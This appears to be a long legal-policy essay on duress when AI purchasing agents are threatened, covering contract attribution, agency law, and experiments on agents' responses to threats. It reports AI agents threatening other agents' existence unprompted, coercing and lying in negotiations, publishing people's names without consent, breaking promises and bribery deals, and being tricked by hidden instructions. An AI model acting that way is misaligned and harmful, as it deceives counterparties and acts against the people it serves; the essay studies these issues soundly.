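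Official guidance on AI and private law helps little. In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of senior judges and lawyers, concluded that existing English law can largely deal with harm from AI, according to SCL's *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms* (2026). Stevens & Bolton note, however, that the taskforce considered only unintended harm and that its statement does not bind courts. The statement therefore does not cover deliberate pressure, such as a supplier's threat to withhold goods.

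### Contracts that no person read

Every American state except New York has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model statute, according to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*. Most did so before language models existed. Under section 14 of the act, as enacted in Massachusetts (Massachusetts General Court, *Section 14*), two programs can form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" what they did.

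The comments to the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws' *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (1999)* treat a program as a tool with no will of its own, and people generally answer for what their tools do. The intention that a contract requires comes from programming the machine and using it. The drafters foresaw that programs might one day learn and rewrite their own instructions, and left courts to adapt the definition of "electronic agent" if that happened.

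The act leaves ordinary contract law unchanged, so automated contracts are no harder to get out of than others. Its comments allow a person to disown a signed electronic record by proving "fraud, forgery, or other invalidating cause", and duress is such a cause.

English law reaches the same position without a special statute. *The impact of agentic AI on English contract law* (Holder and McDonald, 2026) explains that software cannot be a party because it has no legal personality, so the contracts it makes are those of whoever deployed it. Courts judge intention by how a reasonable person would understand the parties' conduct. In 2021 the Law Commission, which advises the government on law reform, concluded that existing law could handle contracts in computer code (Law Commission, *Smart contracts*). Norton Rose Fulbright's *Smart legal contracts under English law* reports that where programs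 exchange offers without any people involved, the Commission would ask whether the parties had "held out" those programs for the purpose of reaching an agreement. A retailer that tells suppliers to negotiate with its agent has plainly held that agent out in this way.

Taylor Wessing (2022) reports that the Law Commission expected no new problems with duress, because any trouble would probably arise in the dealings before the contract. That reasoning is less reassuring for the retailer because its software conducted those dealings.

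In 2024, the United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) adopted a Model Law on Automated Contracting, which has no force until a state enacts it. Unless the parties agree on another procedure, article 7 attributes a system's action to the person who uses the system for that purpose, even if the outcome was unexpected. The accompanying guide (UNCITRAL, 2025) suggests looking at who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefited from the action. Each of these factors points to the retailer, even if its agent runs on another company's model.

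Attribution also applies to the side making the threat. Under article 10, using an automated system does not by itself excuse anyone from the consequences of breaking a legal rule. If the supplier's agent came up with the threat overnight and nobody at the supplier knew, the message still came from the supplier's own software and counts as the supplier's. The supplier should therefore not be able to claim innocence, as it could if a freight company had made the threat without its knowledge.

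### Is an AI agent an agent in law?

A person who buys for the retailer is its agent in the legal sense. She has agreed to act on its behalf and under its control, owes it loyalty, and may have to compensate it if she betrays it. Scholars disagree about how much of agency law is useful for software.

Deborah DeMott, who was responsible for the American Law Institute's current restatement of agency law, argues in *When Agentic AI Met the Common Law of Agency* (2026) that an AI agent is not a legal agent. Mik (2026), in *A Warning on Agentic AI*, quotes her description of it as "an instrumentality created by its developer and deployed by its user". Agency requires a consensual relationship between two persons, but software is not a person and has no assets to pay damages.

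DeMott would still borrow the doctrine of apparent authority, which binds a business to a deal its representative made if the business led the other side to believe the representative was authorized to make it. She thinks the doctrine could supply "anchor points for liability" when a company presents software as able to make deals on its behalf.

Mik doubts that the doctrine of apparent authority is needed, since users already answer for their tools. The doctrine also assumes that the customer sees a representative acting for a business, whereas someone using a shop's chatbot may see only the shop. In *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024), the airline's chatbot wrongly told a customer that he could claim a bereavement discount after travelling. The airline argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, but a Canadian tribunal treated it as part of the website and ordered the airline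 to compensate him. Mik thinks the doctrine would be even harder to apply between two AI agents.

Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, also decline to apply agency law directly to software, but they use it as a list of problems for engineers to solve. One problem is an agent exceeding its authority, which they would address partly through the interfaces that connect the agent to other systems. For example, the retailer's ordering system could reject any price above the contract price, whatever the agent had told the supplier. They also argue that developers should train AI agents to observe a duty of loyalty, which current computer science lacks.

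*Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) uses agency law and the economic theory of delegation to identify similar problems, including that agents may know things their users do not. Kolt is less confident about the usual solutions. A firm can reward a human buyer, monitor her work and sue her, but these methods may fail with software that acts very quickly and for reasons its user cannot interpret.

The software would not owe the $10,000 under any of these positions. The disagreement matters more when the agent has ignored its instructions, or when a court has to decide what the retailer knew.

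### Can a supplier coerce a program?

The modern tests for duress do not require an overborne will, so they do not support the argument the supplier might make, that duress is impossible because a program has no will to overbear. The threat worked through the program and endangered the retailer.

Courts already release companies from agreements made under threat, even though a company, like an AI agent, cannot feel fear. A court released Loral, which made Navy radar sets, from its agreement with Austin, although Loral's managers faced no personal danger. It would be odd if Loral had lost its duress defence because it let software answer Austin's letter.

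The supplier could make a better argument that the retailer's assent began before any threat, with the original instruction. Patel (2026), in *Contracting By Agent*, points out that a user's assent may be spread across the original instruction, the standing settings and the agent's final click. But the original instruction does not explain why the agent later promised another $10,000 for goods the retailer had already bought.

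*Quoine v B2C2*, a Singapore case that Castle (2022) cites in *Smart Contracts*, could help the supplier. It concerned programs that traded with each other. In 2017, a fault on Quoine's cryptocurrency exchange led B2C2's program to sell ether at about 250 times the market rate. Quoine reversed the trades and argued that the contracts were void for mistake, which depended on whether B2C2 knew that the other side was mistaken. B2C2's program had traded without human involvement, so a majority of the Court of Appeal examined the programmer's state of mind. He had not known of any mistake, and B2C2 won.

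If courts applied that approach to duress, they would look for a threat against the programmer, and almost no automated contract would count as made under duress. They have good reason not to, because mistake depends on what somebody knew, whereas duress depends on what caused the agreement. B2C2's program was also deterministic, meaning it always gave the same output for the same input, so its programmer's thinking was a fair guide to its trades. The Law Commission reasoned in a similar way about mistakes by programs that follow a programmer's instructions, as Norton Rose Fulbright explain. By contrast, a retailer that rents a language model did not write it and cannot foresee each reply. UNCITRAL considered a general rule for inferring a user's state of mind from the system's design and the circumstances of its use, but decided to leave the matter to judges.

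### Proving duress when software gave in

Whether the supplier's threat was illegitimate depends on what the supplier threatened and why, not on whether the customer used an AI agent. But using an agent makes it less certain whether the threat caused the agreement, whether the customer had alternatives, and whether the customer protested.

It might be easier to test whether a threat caused an agreement with an AI agent than with a person. An expert could restore the agent to its state before the threat and run the negotiation many times, half with the threat and half with a polite request for the same $10,000. Suppose the agent agrees in 90% of the runs with the threat and 5% of the runs without it. If the threat never makes the agent less willing to agree, then in about 94% of the cases where it agreed under threat, it would have refused the polite request.

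If the agent agrees to 60% of polite requests, the figure drops to a third. The supplier could then argue that the retailer's agent would probably have paid anyway. If an English judge required the retailer to prove otherwise, its claim would fail, although it might still succeed under the more generous rule in *Barton v Armstrong* for threats of violence. These tests would be weak evidence if the developer had changed the model since the threat or the retailer had not kept the agent's instructions.

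American law protects timid victims, but it is unclear whether that helps a retailer whose agent gives in too easily. The retailer may have a weaker claim because it chose its agent, perhaps a cheap one, whereas a timid person does not choose his temperament. But the supplier still set out to exploit the agent's weakness.

A court deciding whether the retailer had reasonable alternatives would probably consider what the retailer could have done, not just what its agent could do. If a manager could have phoned another wholesaler, the retailer is unlikely to be excused because its agent could not make phone calls. Software may also be held to a higher standard in searching for alternatives, since a human buyer with an hour to spare might call five sellers, but an agent could send inquiries to fifty.

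Prompt protest is the least certain part of the claim. Suppose the agent records the threat on Tuesday, the goods arrive on Thursday, and nobody reads the record until March. The retailer must object within a reasonable time after the pressure ends, but it is unclear whether that time starts on Thursday or in March. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act treats a message as received even if nobody is aware of it, but this does not determine what the retailer knew about the threat.

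Under agency law, a principal generally has notice of important facts that its agent knows. If courts extended this rule to software, the retailer would be treated as having known everything on Thursday, and months of silence could look like acceptance. Mik reports that DeMott sees an advantage in such a rule because it would simplify litigation about systems that are hard to inspect. Mik herself is wary of it because the rule developed for what people remember, and a company could be treated as knowing everything its model had processed or might have inferred.

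If the time to object to a coerced agreement started only when a person at the company learned of the threat, the company could keep its right to cancel by never reading its agent's records. It would be fairer to start that period when a reasonably careful business would have checked the records, which for a $10,000 contract change might be within days of delivery.

Attributing agents' knowledge to the companies that use them could also hurt the supplier. In the dispute over "exceptional" freight costs, much depends on whether the supplier honestly believed its reading of the clause. If its agent concluded that the clause did not apply but sent the demand anyway, a rule attributing this conclusion to the supplier would help show bad faith. Without such a rule, the supplier might benefit from its managers' ignorance.

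### Threats against the negotiator

The law of treaties treats a threat against a country's negotiator differently from a threat against the country. Article 52 of the Vienna Convention covers unlawful force against a state. Article 51 covers coercion of its representative "through acts or threats directed against him", and consent obtained that way has no legal effect. The International Law Commission, which drafted the rule, meant it to cover threats to expose an envoy's private life or injure his family, as well as violence.

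Both kinds of pressure can occur together. In March 1939, German leaders summoned the Czechoslovak president, Emil Hácha, to Berlin and pressed him through the night to place his country under German protection. They threatened the state by saying they would bomb Prague, but they also put pressure on Hácha himself, who was elderly and ill and collapsed before he signed.

The distinction matters because a threatened envoy may give up something his country values to save himself. Suppose the supplier tells the retailer's human buyer that it will reveal her affair unless she accepts the surcharge. The retailer would lose nothing if she refused, and might never have agreed to the surcharge itself. But a threat to withhold the goods threatens the retailer, whether a person or a program reads it.

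Some threats aimed at the software are really threats against its user. If the supplier threatens to flood the retailer's agent with messages until it stops working, the retailer could lose its purchasing system days before a sale. Carrying out the threat would probably be a crime or a tort, so the retailer could rely on the ordinary law of duress.

A threat to shut down or retrain the agent unless it agrees is harder to classify. Even if the supplier could not carry out the threat and the retailer would lose nothing by refusing, a model trained on human writing might still give in, much as a frightened employee would. Article 51 is a poor guide here because the law on automated contracts treats the agent as a tool, so there is no representative to protect. The retailer could argue that an improper threat caused its assent, but it would struggle to show that it had no reasonable alternative,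 since it could have refused without loss.

The retailer might do better under article 8 of UNCITRAL's model law, an optional rule about unexpected actions. Under this rule, the supplier cannot rely on the agent's acceptance if the retailer could not reasonably have expected it and the supplier knew, or should have known, that the retailer did not expect it. A supplier that has searched for wording that makes buying agents give in will have trouble denying this. In the United States, the retailer could also argue that the supplier did not seek the price change in good faith.

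If the supplier breaks into the agent and sends itself an acceptance, this resembles seizing someone's hand to force a signature, so there is no contract. A message with hidden instructions that trick the agent into accepting falls somewhere between hacking and fraud, because the agent still sends the acceptance itself. There is no settled rule on whether the resulting contract would be void or voidable.

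Article 51 would not always suit victims in commerce, because it would stop the retailer from keeping a coerced order for goods that later doubled in price.

### When the agent exceeds its authority

Before arguing duress, the retailer should check whether its agent had the power to agree. Suppose the retailer told the agent never to accept an increase above $2,000. If the supplier knew about the limit, the retailer can say that it never agreed to the $10,000, without having to prove that the supplier's threat was illegitimate or that the retailer had no alternative.

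A secret limit on the agent's authority is much less useful to the retailer. If the retailer has told suppliers that the agent can change orders, the supplier may rely on the agent's apparent authority. That authority must come from what the retailer said or did, so the agent cannot create it by claiming to have permission. Treating the agent as a tool leads to much the same result, because a reasonable supplier would take the acceptance as the retailer's own unless it had reason to know otherwise.

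The retailer could therefore put the limit in its contracts. The European Law Institute and UNCITRAL are developing standard terms for businesses that want to agree in advance on how their automated systems will make contracts, according to *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions*. Such terms could name the manager who must sign any price change.

A business can be bound by a deal its AI agent had no authority to make if it ratifies the deal, which means accepting it afterward. *AAA Warns Existing Law Cannot Handle Agent Commerce* (Vaughn, 2026) reports the American Arbitration Association's warning that companies could become bound in this way to contracts their AI agents made outside the intended limits. In agency law, ratification normally requires knowledge of the important facts, so the uncertainty about what a company knows from its software matters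 here too.

Keeping the goods should not ratify the surcharge, because the original contract already entitled the retailer to them. Paying the extra $10,000 is riskier. If a manager pays after reading what happened, the payment could both supply the missing authority and confirm the agreement despite the duress. If accounting software pays automatically, the retailer can argue that nobody knowingly accepted anything, but stopping the payment would be safer. If a manager instead approves the surcharge while the supplier still holds the goods, that approval is also given under duress.

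### What the logs can prove

An agent can keep every message it receives, with the time each arrived, whereas a human buyer's account of a threatening phone call is open to dispute. American courts cannot exclude the agent's record merely because it is electronic, but the retailer must still show that the record is genuine.

Patel recommends a log that separates what the user instructed, what the system inferred, what the seller presented and what the agent accepted. For a duress claim, the log should also contain the threat, the agent's estimate of the loss, its inquiries to other sellers and the retailer's later protest. To rerun the negotiation, the retailer would also need the model's version and settings. An agent's written explanation of why it agreed is weaker evidence than a rerun, because a language model can give a reason that did not determine its answer.

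Complete logs can also defeat the retailer's claim. They may show that the agent ignored a message from another seller offering the goods for $6,000 extra, or that the agent had already decided to offer the supplier more money. The retailer would normally have to disclose these records in a lawsuit, and a judge could draw unfavorable conclusions if the retailer had deleted them.

The supplier would have to disclose its records too, and these might show that its agent had calculated the cost of default and planned to deliver even if the retailer refused. Few human negotiators write down that they are bluffing, but a program that compares its options before sending a demand may leave a record of every bluff.

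## How do today's AI agents respond to threats, and do they keep their word?

Some AI agents give in to most threats, while others in the same negotiation refuse most of them. Agents also break many promises they made freely, at least in games played for points. No published experiment appears to have tested whether an agent keeps a coerced promise once the threat is over.

### Threats over a meeting

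In *Inter-Agent Influence*, Smith, Guo and colleagues (2026) had pairs of AI assistants schedule a one-hour meeting for two team leads at the same company. Each assistant saw only its own lead's calendar, which had eight slots. Each lead's first choice clashed with something in the other's calendar, and only one slot was free for both. An assistant chose a slot by placing a hold on it, and the negotiation ended when both assistants held the same slot.

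With ordinary instructions, the assistants settled on a compromise in about 97% of runs. The researchers then told one assistant to get its preferred slot by coercion, and forbade it to give up that slot or suggest another. It could file a bad review of the other principal, which that person's managers would see and nobody could withdraw, or report the other assistant for misconduct, which might get that assistant suspended.

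Assistants with these instructions won their preferred slot in 53.5% of runs, compared with 2.7% under ordinary instructions. Another 44.7% of runs ended with no meeting. The 44.7% is an upper bound, because the researchers mistakenly limited these runs to eight messages instead of twelve. Every failed negotiation reached that limit, and some might have ended in a deal had they continued.

When talks failed, both principals lost, because a slot that suited them both had been available. The researchers scored the coercing side 1 for its preferred slot, 0.5 for another free slot, and 0 for a clash or no meeting. Coercion raised that side's average score only from 0.51 to 0.54, because failed talks cancelled most of the gain.

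The results depended heavily on which model the coercing assistant faced:

| Target model | Coercing side won its preferred slot | No meeting |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 13% | 83% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 79% | 20% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 73% | 26% |

Trying to coerce Claude earned about 0.15 on average, much less than the 0.5 available from an ordinary compromise. Trying to coerce either of the other models earned more than 0.7. At these payoffs, an assistant that didn't know which model it faced would do better by coercing than by compromising only if fewer than about four in ten of its targets resisted as Claude did. A resistant agent can therefore make threats unprofitable. But the researchers chose which agents faced coercion, so the experiment can't show whether resistant agents would receive fewer threats.

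These targets also had less to lose by refusing than the retailer would. If a target gave in, its principal had to move something already booked, which scores 0 on the same scale, as does having no meeting. The retailer loses ten times as much by refusing as by agreeing. An agent that refuses to give in over a meeting might still do so when $100,000 is at stake, especially with instructions like the default prompt in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (2026), which tells it to give in when the threat is likely enough to be carried out and refusing would be far worse for its user.

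The 53.5% figure also includes runs in which nobody made a threat. Across all the paper's experiments, two Claude models made a threat in only 21 of the 4,461 runs where they were told to coerce. Since a coercing assistant rarely moved from its preferred slot, some of its success probably came from refusing to move, which is closer to hard bargaining than to coercion.

In the paper's other experiments, the target had to approve or reject a request. Targets that rejected it after a threat usually named the threat and said it had no bearing on the decision.

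Lies worked better than threats. Assistants allowed to lie won their preferred slot in 69.7% of runs, and only 13.4% ended without a meeting. Even Claude gave way in 53% of these runs. A supplier's agent might therefore do better by inventing a dock strike than by openly threatening to withhold the goods.

### Agents that threaten without being told to

A supplier might not intend to threaten anyone. In 2026, researchers gave AI models ordinary office work that required something small from another AI agent, such as a tidied data file. The other agent always politely refused. The model had not been told to apply pressure. It could write to the agent again, report that the task had failed, or claim that the task was done.

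The results differed by developer. Four models, from OpenAI, Google, xAI and DeepSeek, threatened the other agent's existence in 89 of 120 conversations, while two models from Anthropic did so in 1 of 60. The models had to rate their own messages on a scale of pressure that ended in such threats, which may have prompted the threats. But when the researchers hid the scale, the first four models still made them in 109 of 240 conversations if described as coordinators and 166 of 240 if described as managers.

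The researchers designed the test to bring out coercion, so the rates are probably higher than in everyday use. They also didn't check whether a model would carry out its threats, and threatening to shut down a subordinate is different from threatening another company's sale. Even so, a supplier's agent may respond to a refusal with threats that nobody at the supplier wanted. Telling agents not to coerce may help, since no model given that instruction threatened the other agent's existence.

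Claude was restrained in this test and reluctant to threaten in the scheduling experiment, but it may not behave this way in every role. In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), three models played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises. Claude Sonnet 4, an older model, threatened strategic nuclear strikes in 64% of its games.

Those threats seldom worked. After one side took a nuclear-level action, which ranged from raising an alert to using the weapons, the other side de-escalated only 25% of the time. The models never chose any of the eight kinds of concession available to them, which ranged from a minimal one to complete surrender. A model whose role is to defend a country's reputation may refuse demands that it would accept if it were acting as a scheduling assistant.

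### Giving in to guilt

Agents can also make large concessions without being threatened. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues describe how twenty researchers spent two weeks in February 2026 looking for weaknesses in agents with their own email accounts, files and chat channels.

One of the agents, Ash, had published a document naming six researchers without their consent. When one of the researchers, Alex, complained that this had violated his privacy, Ash apologised and offered to remove his name. Alex dismissed this and each later offer as inadequate, and Ash then deleted the researchers' names and details from its stored memory. It refused to delete its whole memory file, but agreed to leave the chat server and told other users that it was done responding.

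The nearest legal comparison is undue influence, the abuse of trust or dependence. Some of what happened resembles the warning signs in *Odorizzi*, the case of a teacher whose superiors made him resign. Alex said there was "no other option", pressed Ash to act quickly, and gained support when a second researcher caught Ash in an apparent contradiction. But Alex wasn't Ash's owner or adviser, and Ash had no reason to assume he was looking after its interests. A court would probably see Alex as an angry stranger with a partly justified complaint.

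A supplier could use the same method on a buying agent that had made a real mistake, such as revealing a confidential price, by rejecting every apology until the agent offered money. The retailer would then struggle to show either duress or undue influence. Shapira and colleagues think Ash was vulnerable because developers train models to be helpful and to respond to people's distress.

After Ash had promised for more than an hour to leave, its owner told it that the server was Ash's and that it should remove anyone who wanted it gone. Ash replied that it would stay. This is the closest any of these studies comes to showing an agent drop a promise it made under pressure. But the owner stepped in while Alex was still complaining, so Ash never had to decide what to do after the pressure ended. Ash also couldn't have kept its promise alone, because only an administrator could remove it from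 the server.

This was one conversation with one agent running on the model Kimi K2.5. The researchers wanted to show that such failures can happen, not to measure how often they do.

### Promises made without a threat

*Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models in six games, each played once. In one game, diners have agreed to split a bill equally, so anyone who orders an expensive dish makes the others pay for most of it. The researchers told the model what it and the other diners had publicly said they would order, then asked it to choose in private.

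The models broke their announced promises in 56.6% of cases on average, ranging from 29.4% for a small Qwen model to 68.2% for Gemini 3 Flash. For most of the broken promises, the model's written reasoning contained no acknowledgment that it was breaking one.

These rates are weak evidence of an agent's attitude to its own promises, because the researchers made up the announcements, attached no penalty to breaking them, and told the models to maximise their payout. A model that followed this instruction literally would break any promise that reduced its payout. The models did behave as if they had some concern for others. They broke promises 72.9% of the time when doing so would benefit them without hurting the group, compared with 38.4% when they would gain at the group's expense.

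A second experiment, which Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Lie*, ran over ten rounds, let the models make their own announcements. In each round, five agents wrote a private plan, announced what they would do, and then acted. The share of announcements they broke varied enormously from game to game:

| Model | Lowest rate in any game | Highest rate in any game |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 15.3% | 96.7% |
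| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0% | 61.9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 10.2% | 98.6% |

An agent that keeps its word in one kind of deal may break it in another, so a supplier can't look up a single honesty rate for any of these models. In the games with the most broken announcements, the model had usually written in advance, in its private plan, that it would do something else.

Repeated play made some models more honest. In the dinner game, Claude broke every announcement in the first round but only 6% in the second, whereas GPT-5.2 broke at least 90% in every round. Breaking an announcement wasn't always harmful. The Llama agents said they would order the expensive dish but ordered the cheap one, which left them all better off.

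Mixing models caused a different problem. Some treated an announcement as a commitment and others treated it as just talk, which led to differences in earnings that appeared in the first round and lasted through the tenth. An honest supplier that pays for air freight could have the same problem if the retailer's agent runs on a model that disregards its own promises.

Seyedin, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker*, studied something closer to a bargain. Five agents contributed tokens to a shared fund and regularly elected a manager, who could reward or punish the others. Candidates could privately offer rewards for votes. The agents fulfilled only 18% of the deals that the researchers could trace from start to finish. The voter broke 39% and the manager broke 33%.

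A manager who had already received the promised vote was in roughly the same position as the retailer after delivery, since giving the reward would bring no further benefit until the next election. The same agents were much more reliable about promises they made to the whole group. Even the least honest model, Qwen Plus, broke only 13.3% of its explicit promises to contribute a particular amount. Each version of the game ran only five times, so the exact percentages may not be reliable, but there is a large gap between how often the agents kept private deals and how often they kept public promises.

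Payne's war games suggest that promises may also become less reliable as the stakes rise. Each turn, a model announced what it intended to do and then chose its action. Announcements and actions matched about 70% of the time overall. Claude's matched for 84% of its minor actions, but 60% to 70% of its more serious actions went further than it had announced. Bluffing is normal in such games, and a declared intention is weaker than a promise. Still, the pattern is another reason for suppliers not to rely on small test surcharges.

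### The experiment that is missing

None of these studies measured whether an agent keeps a coerced promise once the threat is gone. In the scheduling experiment, an agent that gave in had no promise left to keep, because the meeting was fixed as soon as the holds matched. The experiments on promises did not compare promises made under threat with promises made freely.

Even together, results on how agents respond to threats and whether they keep ordinary promises don't show whether they would keep promises made under threat. An agent that breaks ordinary promises would probably break coerced ones too. But an agent that keeps ordinary promises might pay the supplier because it promised to, or refuse because it treats the threat as canceling the obligation.

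Researchers could test this by continuing the retailer's case past delivery. The agent would agree to pay $10,000, receive the goods, and get the invoice after the supplier had lost all its leverage. In other runs, the same agent would owe the same sum for air freight during a real dock strike, for replacement stock after a flood, or for an ordinary purchase. Paying 95% of these other bills but 10% of the coerced ones would show that the agent treats coerced promises differently, while paying half of each would show that it is unreliable in general.

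The instructions should not tell the agent to maximise its earnings, since that could determine the result. The researchers should also test a fresh copy of the agent by giving it the invoice and only the records of the negotiation. In a real company, the invoice may arrive several weeks later, and the copy that pays it may not be the one that received the threat.

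## What rule should a negotiating agent follow?

Until someone runs that experiment, a retailer can't be sure what its agent will do when the $10,000 invoice arrives, so it should give the agent a rule. The agent should probably tell suppliers in advance that it will keep its commitments unless the other side made an illegitimate threat, and leave the final decision to the retailer. Whatever the rule, the agent should not promise money it does not intend to pay.

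An alternative is to trust the agent's judgment. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell and Carlsmith), which sets out how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, generally favors judgment over fixed rules, but says rules make more sense when mistakes are very costly, when judgment may be unreliable, or when the lack of a firm commitment would encourage people to manipulate the model. The last condition clearly applies to extortion, because a supplier can keep rewording its demand until an agent that decides case by case gives in.

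### Five possible rules

The agent could perform every commitment. Nobody would have to decide what counts as a threat, so the retailer could not escape a bad deal by calling it coerced. During a dock strike, an honest supplier could pay for air freight without worrying that the retailer would refuse to reimburse it next month. A threatened retailer could pay under protest and sue to get the money back. But few firms would sue over $10,000, and suppliers would learn that threats work.

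Alternatively, the agent could refuse to keep any promise extracted by threat. Extortionists would then gain nothing from a promise, even when the sum is too small to justify a lawsuit. The rule also fits Chwang's view that coerced promises have no moral weight. Its main drawback is that the struggling supplier can't rely on the agent's word and so defaults.

A legal-style test is narrower. The retailer could tell its agent to refuse to pay only if the supplier threatened something it had no right to do, the threat was a significant reason for agreeing, and the retailer had no reasonable alternative. Even then, the agent should pay a surcharge that only covers a documented cost increase that neither side foresaw, so that the struggling supplier can deliver. Both sides could then roughly predict which promises will hold, and a court would often reach the same result. The test is hard to apply,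 though, because the agent rarely sees the supplier's accounts.

Under a referral rule, the agent sends every suspected case to its principal. The retailer's money and reputation are at stake, and the law lets the retailer, not its software, choose whether to set an agreement aside. A manager may also know that the supplier is an old partner in trouble. But the manager still needs a standard for deciding, and may start approving everything unread if the agent asks too often. Askell and Carlsmith count unnecessary check-ins on simple tasks as a fault.

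Finally, the retailer could announce in advance that it will not honor coerced commitments. An announcement deters extortion from the start, unlike a secret policy, and suppliers that have read it can't complain that the agent misled them. But an extorting supplier may demand cash instead of a commitment, and a vague announcement will also worry honest suppliers.

### The rules applied to five cases

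To compare the rules, we can apply them to the original $10,000 surcharge and to four other cases:

- A supplier's contract ends next month, and it will renew only if the retailer pays $10,000 more. The retailer has nowhere else to buy and agrees.
- A hacker has copied the retailer's customer records. The agent promises $10,000 by Friday if the hacker doesn't publish them.
- After a flood, a second supplier replaces the ruined stock for $10,000 above its usual price.
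- A freight company threatens to destroy the retailer's stock unless the retailer places an order with a supplier that knows nothing about the threat. The supplier has since spent $6,000 on materials.

| Case | Perform everything | Perform nothing coerced | Legal-style test | Refer to the principal | Announce refusal in advance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surcharge on goods already sold | Pay | Don't pay | Don't pay, unless the supplier shows a real cost | Hold the payment and ask | Don't pay |
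| Refusal to renew | Pay | Depends on the baseline | Pay | Ask if in doubt | Depends on the wording |
| Data leak | Pay | Don't pay | Don't pay | Ask at once | Don't pay |
| Rescuer's high price | Pay | Pay | Pay | Pay | Pay |
| Innocent supplier | Perform | Cancel | Perform | Ask, and warn the supplier | Cancel |

The refusal to renew shows that a rule against coerced promises needs a baseline for judging coercion. If the agent used what the retailer expected as the baseline, rather than what the retailer was entitled to, it would refuse to honor a price increase that courts would normally enforce. The legal-style test avoids this mistake. But if the supplier also insists that the retailer drop a valid claim, English and American courts might disagree about whether the promise is binding, so the retailer would have to choose which standard its agent applies.

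In the data case, the promise doesn't end the threat, because the hacker can keep a copy of the records. On Friday the retailer will still be deciding whether to give in. The customers' privacy is also at risk, and the agent has no right to promise to hide the theft from them. European data protection law generally gives a company 72 hours to report such a breach to the regulator, whether or not it pays. An agent that keeps every commitment might also send money to a group under sanctions, which could be illegal.

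All five rules tell the agent to pay the second supplier, because that supplier made no threat. But the agent has to recognise that there was no threat, and its principal saves $10,000 if it doesn't. A much higher price would be a harder test of the rule. If the supplier charged $90,000 above the usual price, the retailer would still be $10,000 better off than if it missed the sale. The agent could borrow from salvage law and pay only what seems fair afterward, but a supplier that expected this would be less willing to ship. The agent should instead haggle before it agrees and then pay what it promised.

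The innocent supplier does worst when the agent refuses to perform anything coerced. An announcement does not protect the supplier either, because it never saw a threat and had no reason to doubt the order. The supplier may spend more every day, so the agent should tell it what happened as soon as doing so no longer endangers the stock. If the retailer then cancels, it should at least cover the $6,000 and try to recover that money from the freight company.

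The legal-style test gives the most sensible results in these cases, and parts of the other rules can make up for its weaknesses. If the retailer publishes the test, suppliers will know which promises it will keep. If the agent refers every promise that seems to fail the test, a manager can ask to see the supplier's costs before refusing to pay.

### Promising without meaning to pay

Suppose the retailer has told its agent never to pay coerced surcharges but has not told its suppliers about this rule. When the agent writes "agreed", it deceives the supplier about whether the retailer will pay. The supplier releases the goods only because it believes the message.

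People have long disagreed about whether it is wrong to lie to someone who is doing wrong. In a 1797 essay, Immanuel Kant argued that it is wrong to lie even to a murderer who asks where his intended victim is hiding. He was answering the French writer Benjamin Constant, who held that we owe the truth only to people who have a right to it. Kant had earlier told his students something closer to Constant's view, that a lie can be a weapon of defense when someone uses force to extract a statement and means to misuse it.

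The self-defense argument has some appeal here. If the retailer could lawfully send a truck and take the goods it had bought, it seems odd to forbid its agent from typing one false word to get them. The supplier also loses nothing it was entitled to, because it still receives the original price.

However, a false promise may do more damage than other lies. Grotius allowed false statements to an enemy in war but made an exception for promises, since a promise gives even an enemy a new right. The law of war makes a similar distinction today. Soldiers may use camouflage and decoys, but they may not pretend to surrender in order to kill. If fake surrenders were common, armies would stop accepting real ones. Similarly, if agents lie whenever they feel threatened, a supplier that could have accepted a promise will insist on cash.

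The agent may also be wrong about who is threatening it. If the dock strike is real, the agent has lied to an honest supplier to get $10,000 worth of air freight. In English and American law, making a promise with no intention of keeping it can be fraud, because it misstates the speaker's present intentions. An English judge said in 1885 that a person's state of mind is a matter of fact. If the retailer instead made a sincere promise and later disputed it, it would only face an argument about whether it owed the money.

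In Anthropic's constitution for Claude, Askell and Carlsmith write that Claude should "basically never directly lie or actively deceive anyone it's interacting with", which includes a supplier as well as the retailer. They want honesty to work almost like one of the constitution's absolute prohibitions, though it is not one. This is partly because Claude talks to so many people that a lie which seems justified in one conversation could damage trust in all the others. The constitution gives negotiation as an example of dealing with people Claude does not represent, and asks Claude to be honest and considerate toward the other side without representing that side's interests.

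The constitution allows ordinary bargaining. Claude can decline to reveal information, so a buying agent need not tell the supplier what a missed sale would cost. But Askell and Carlsmith rule out misleading people with technically true statements. An agent that wrote "I have added the $10,000 to our records", knowing the entry was for a dispute file, would still be deceiving the supplier.

They do exempt performative statements, which both sides know are not sincere, such as lines in a play. If the supplier releases the goods because of a promise, it must have taken the promise seriously, so the promise was not performative, even though someone might argue that nobody expects a victim to mean a promise made at gunpoint.

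OpenAI's current rules are less definite about this case. On October 29, 2026, OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* introduced a new version of the rules built around five values, including honesty and transparency. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises this value as being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about. A false promise seems to violate it, although the summary does not specify whether the model must be truthful with a counterparty as well as with its user.

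It also matters whether the retailer could switch the rule off. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that most of the Model Spec's rules are defaults that users and developers can change. If honesty toward counterparties is one of these defaults, a retailer could tell its agent to make promises it won't keep. Another rule might still stop the agent, because a false promise can be fraud, and *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that the rules users cannot override now put more emphasis on obeying the law.

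Neither document guarantees honest behavior. OpenAI admits that its models do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec, and Anthropic gives a similar warning about Claude.

### Honest ways to respond

An agent under threat can avoid lying by refusing. It can make refusal safer by asking for a few hours, contacting other sellers, and pointing out the damages the supplier would owe for failing to deliver.

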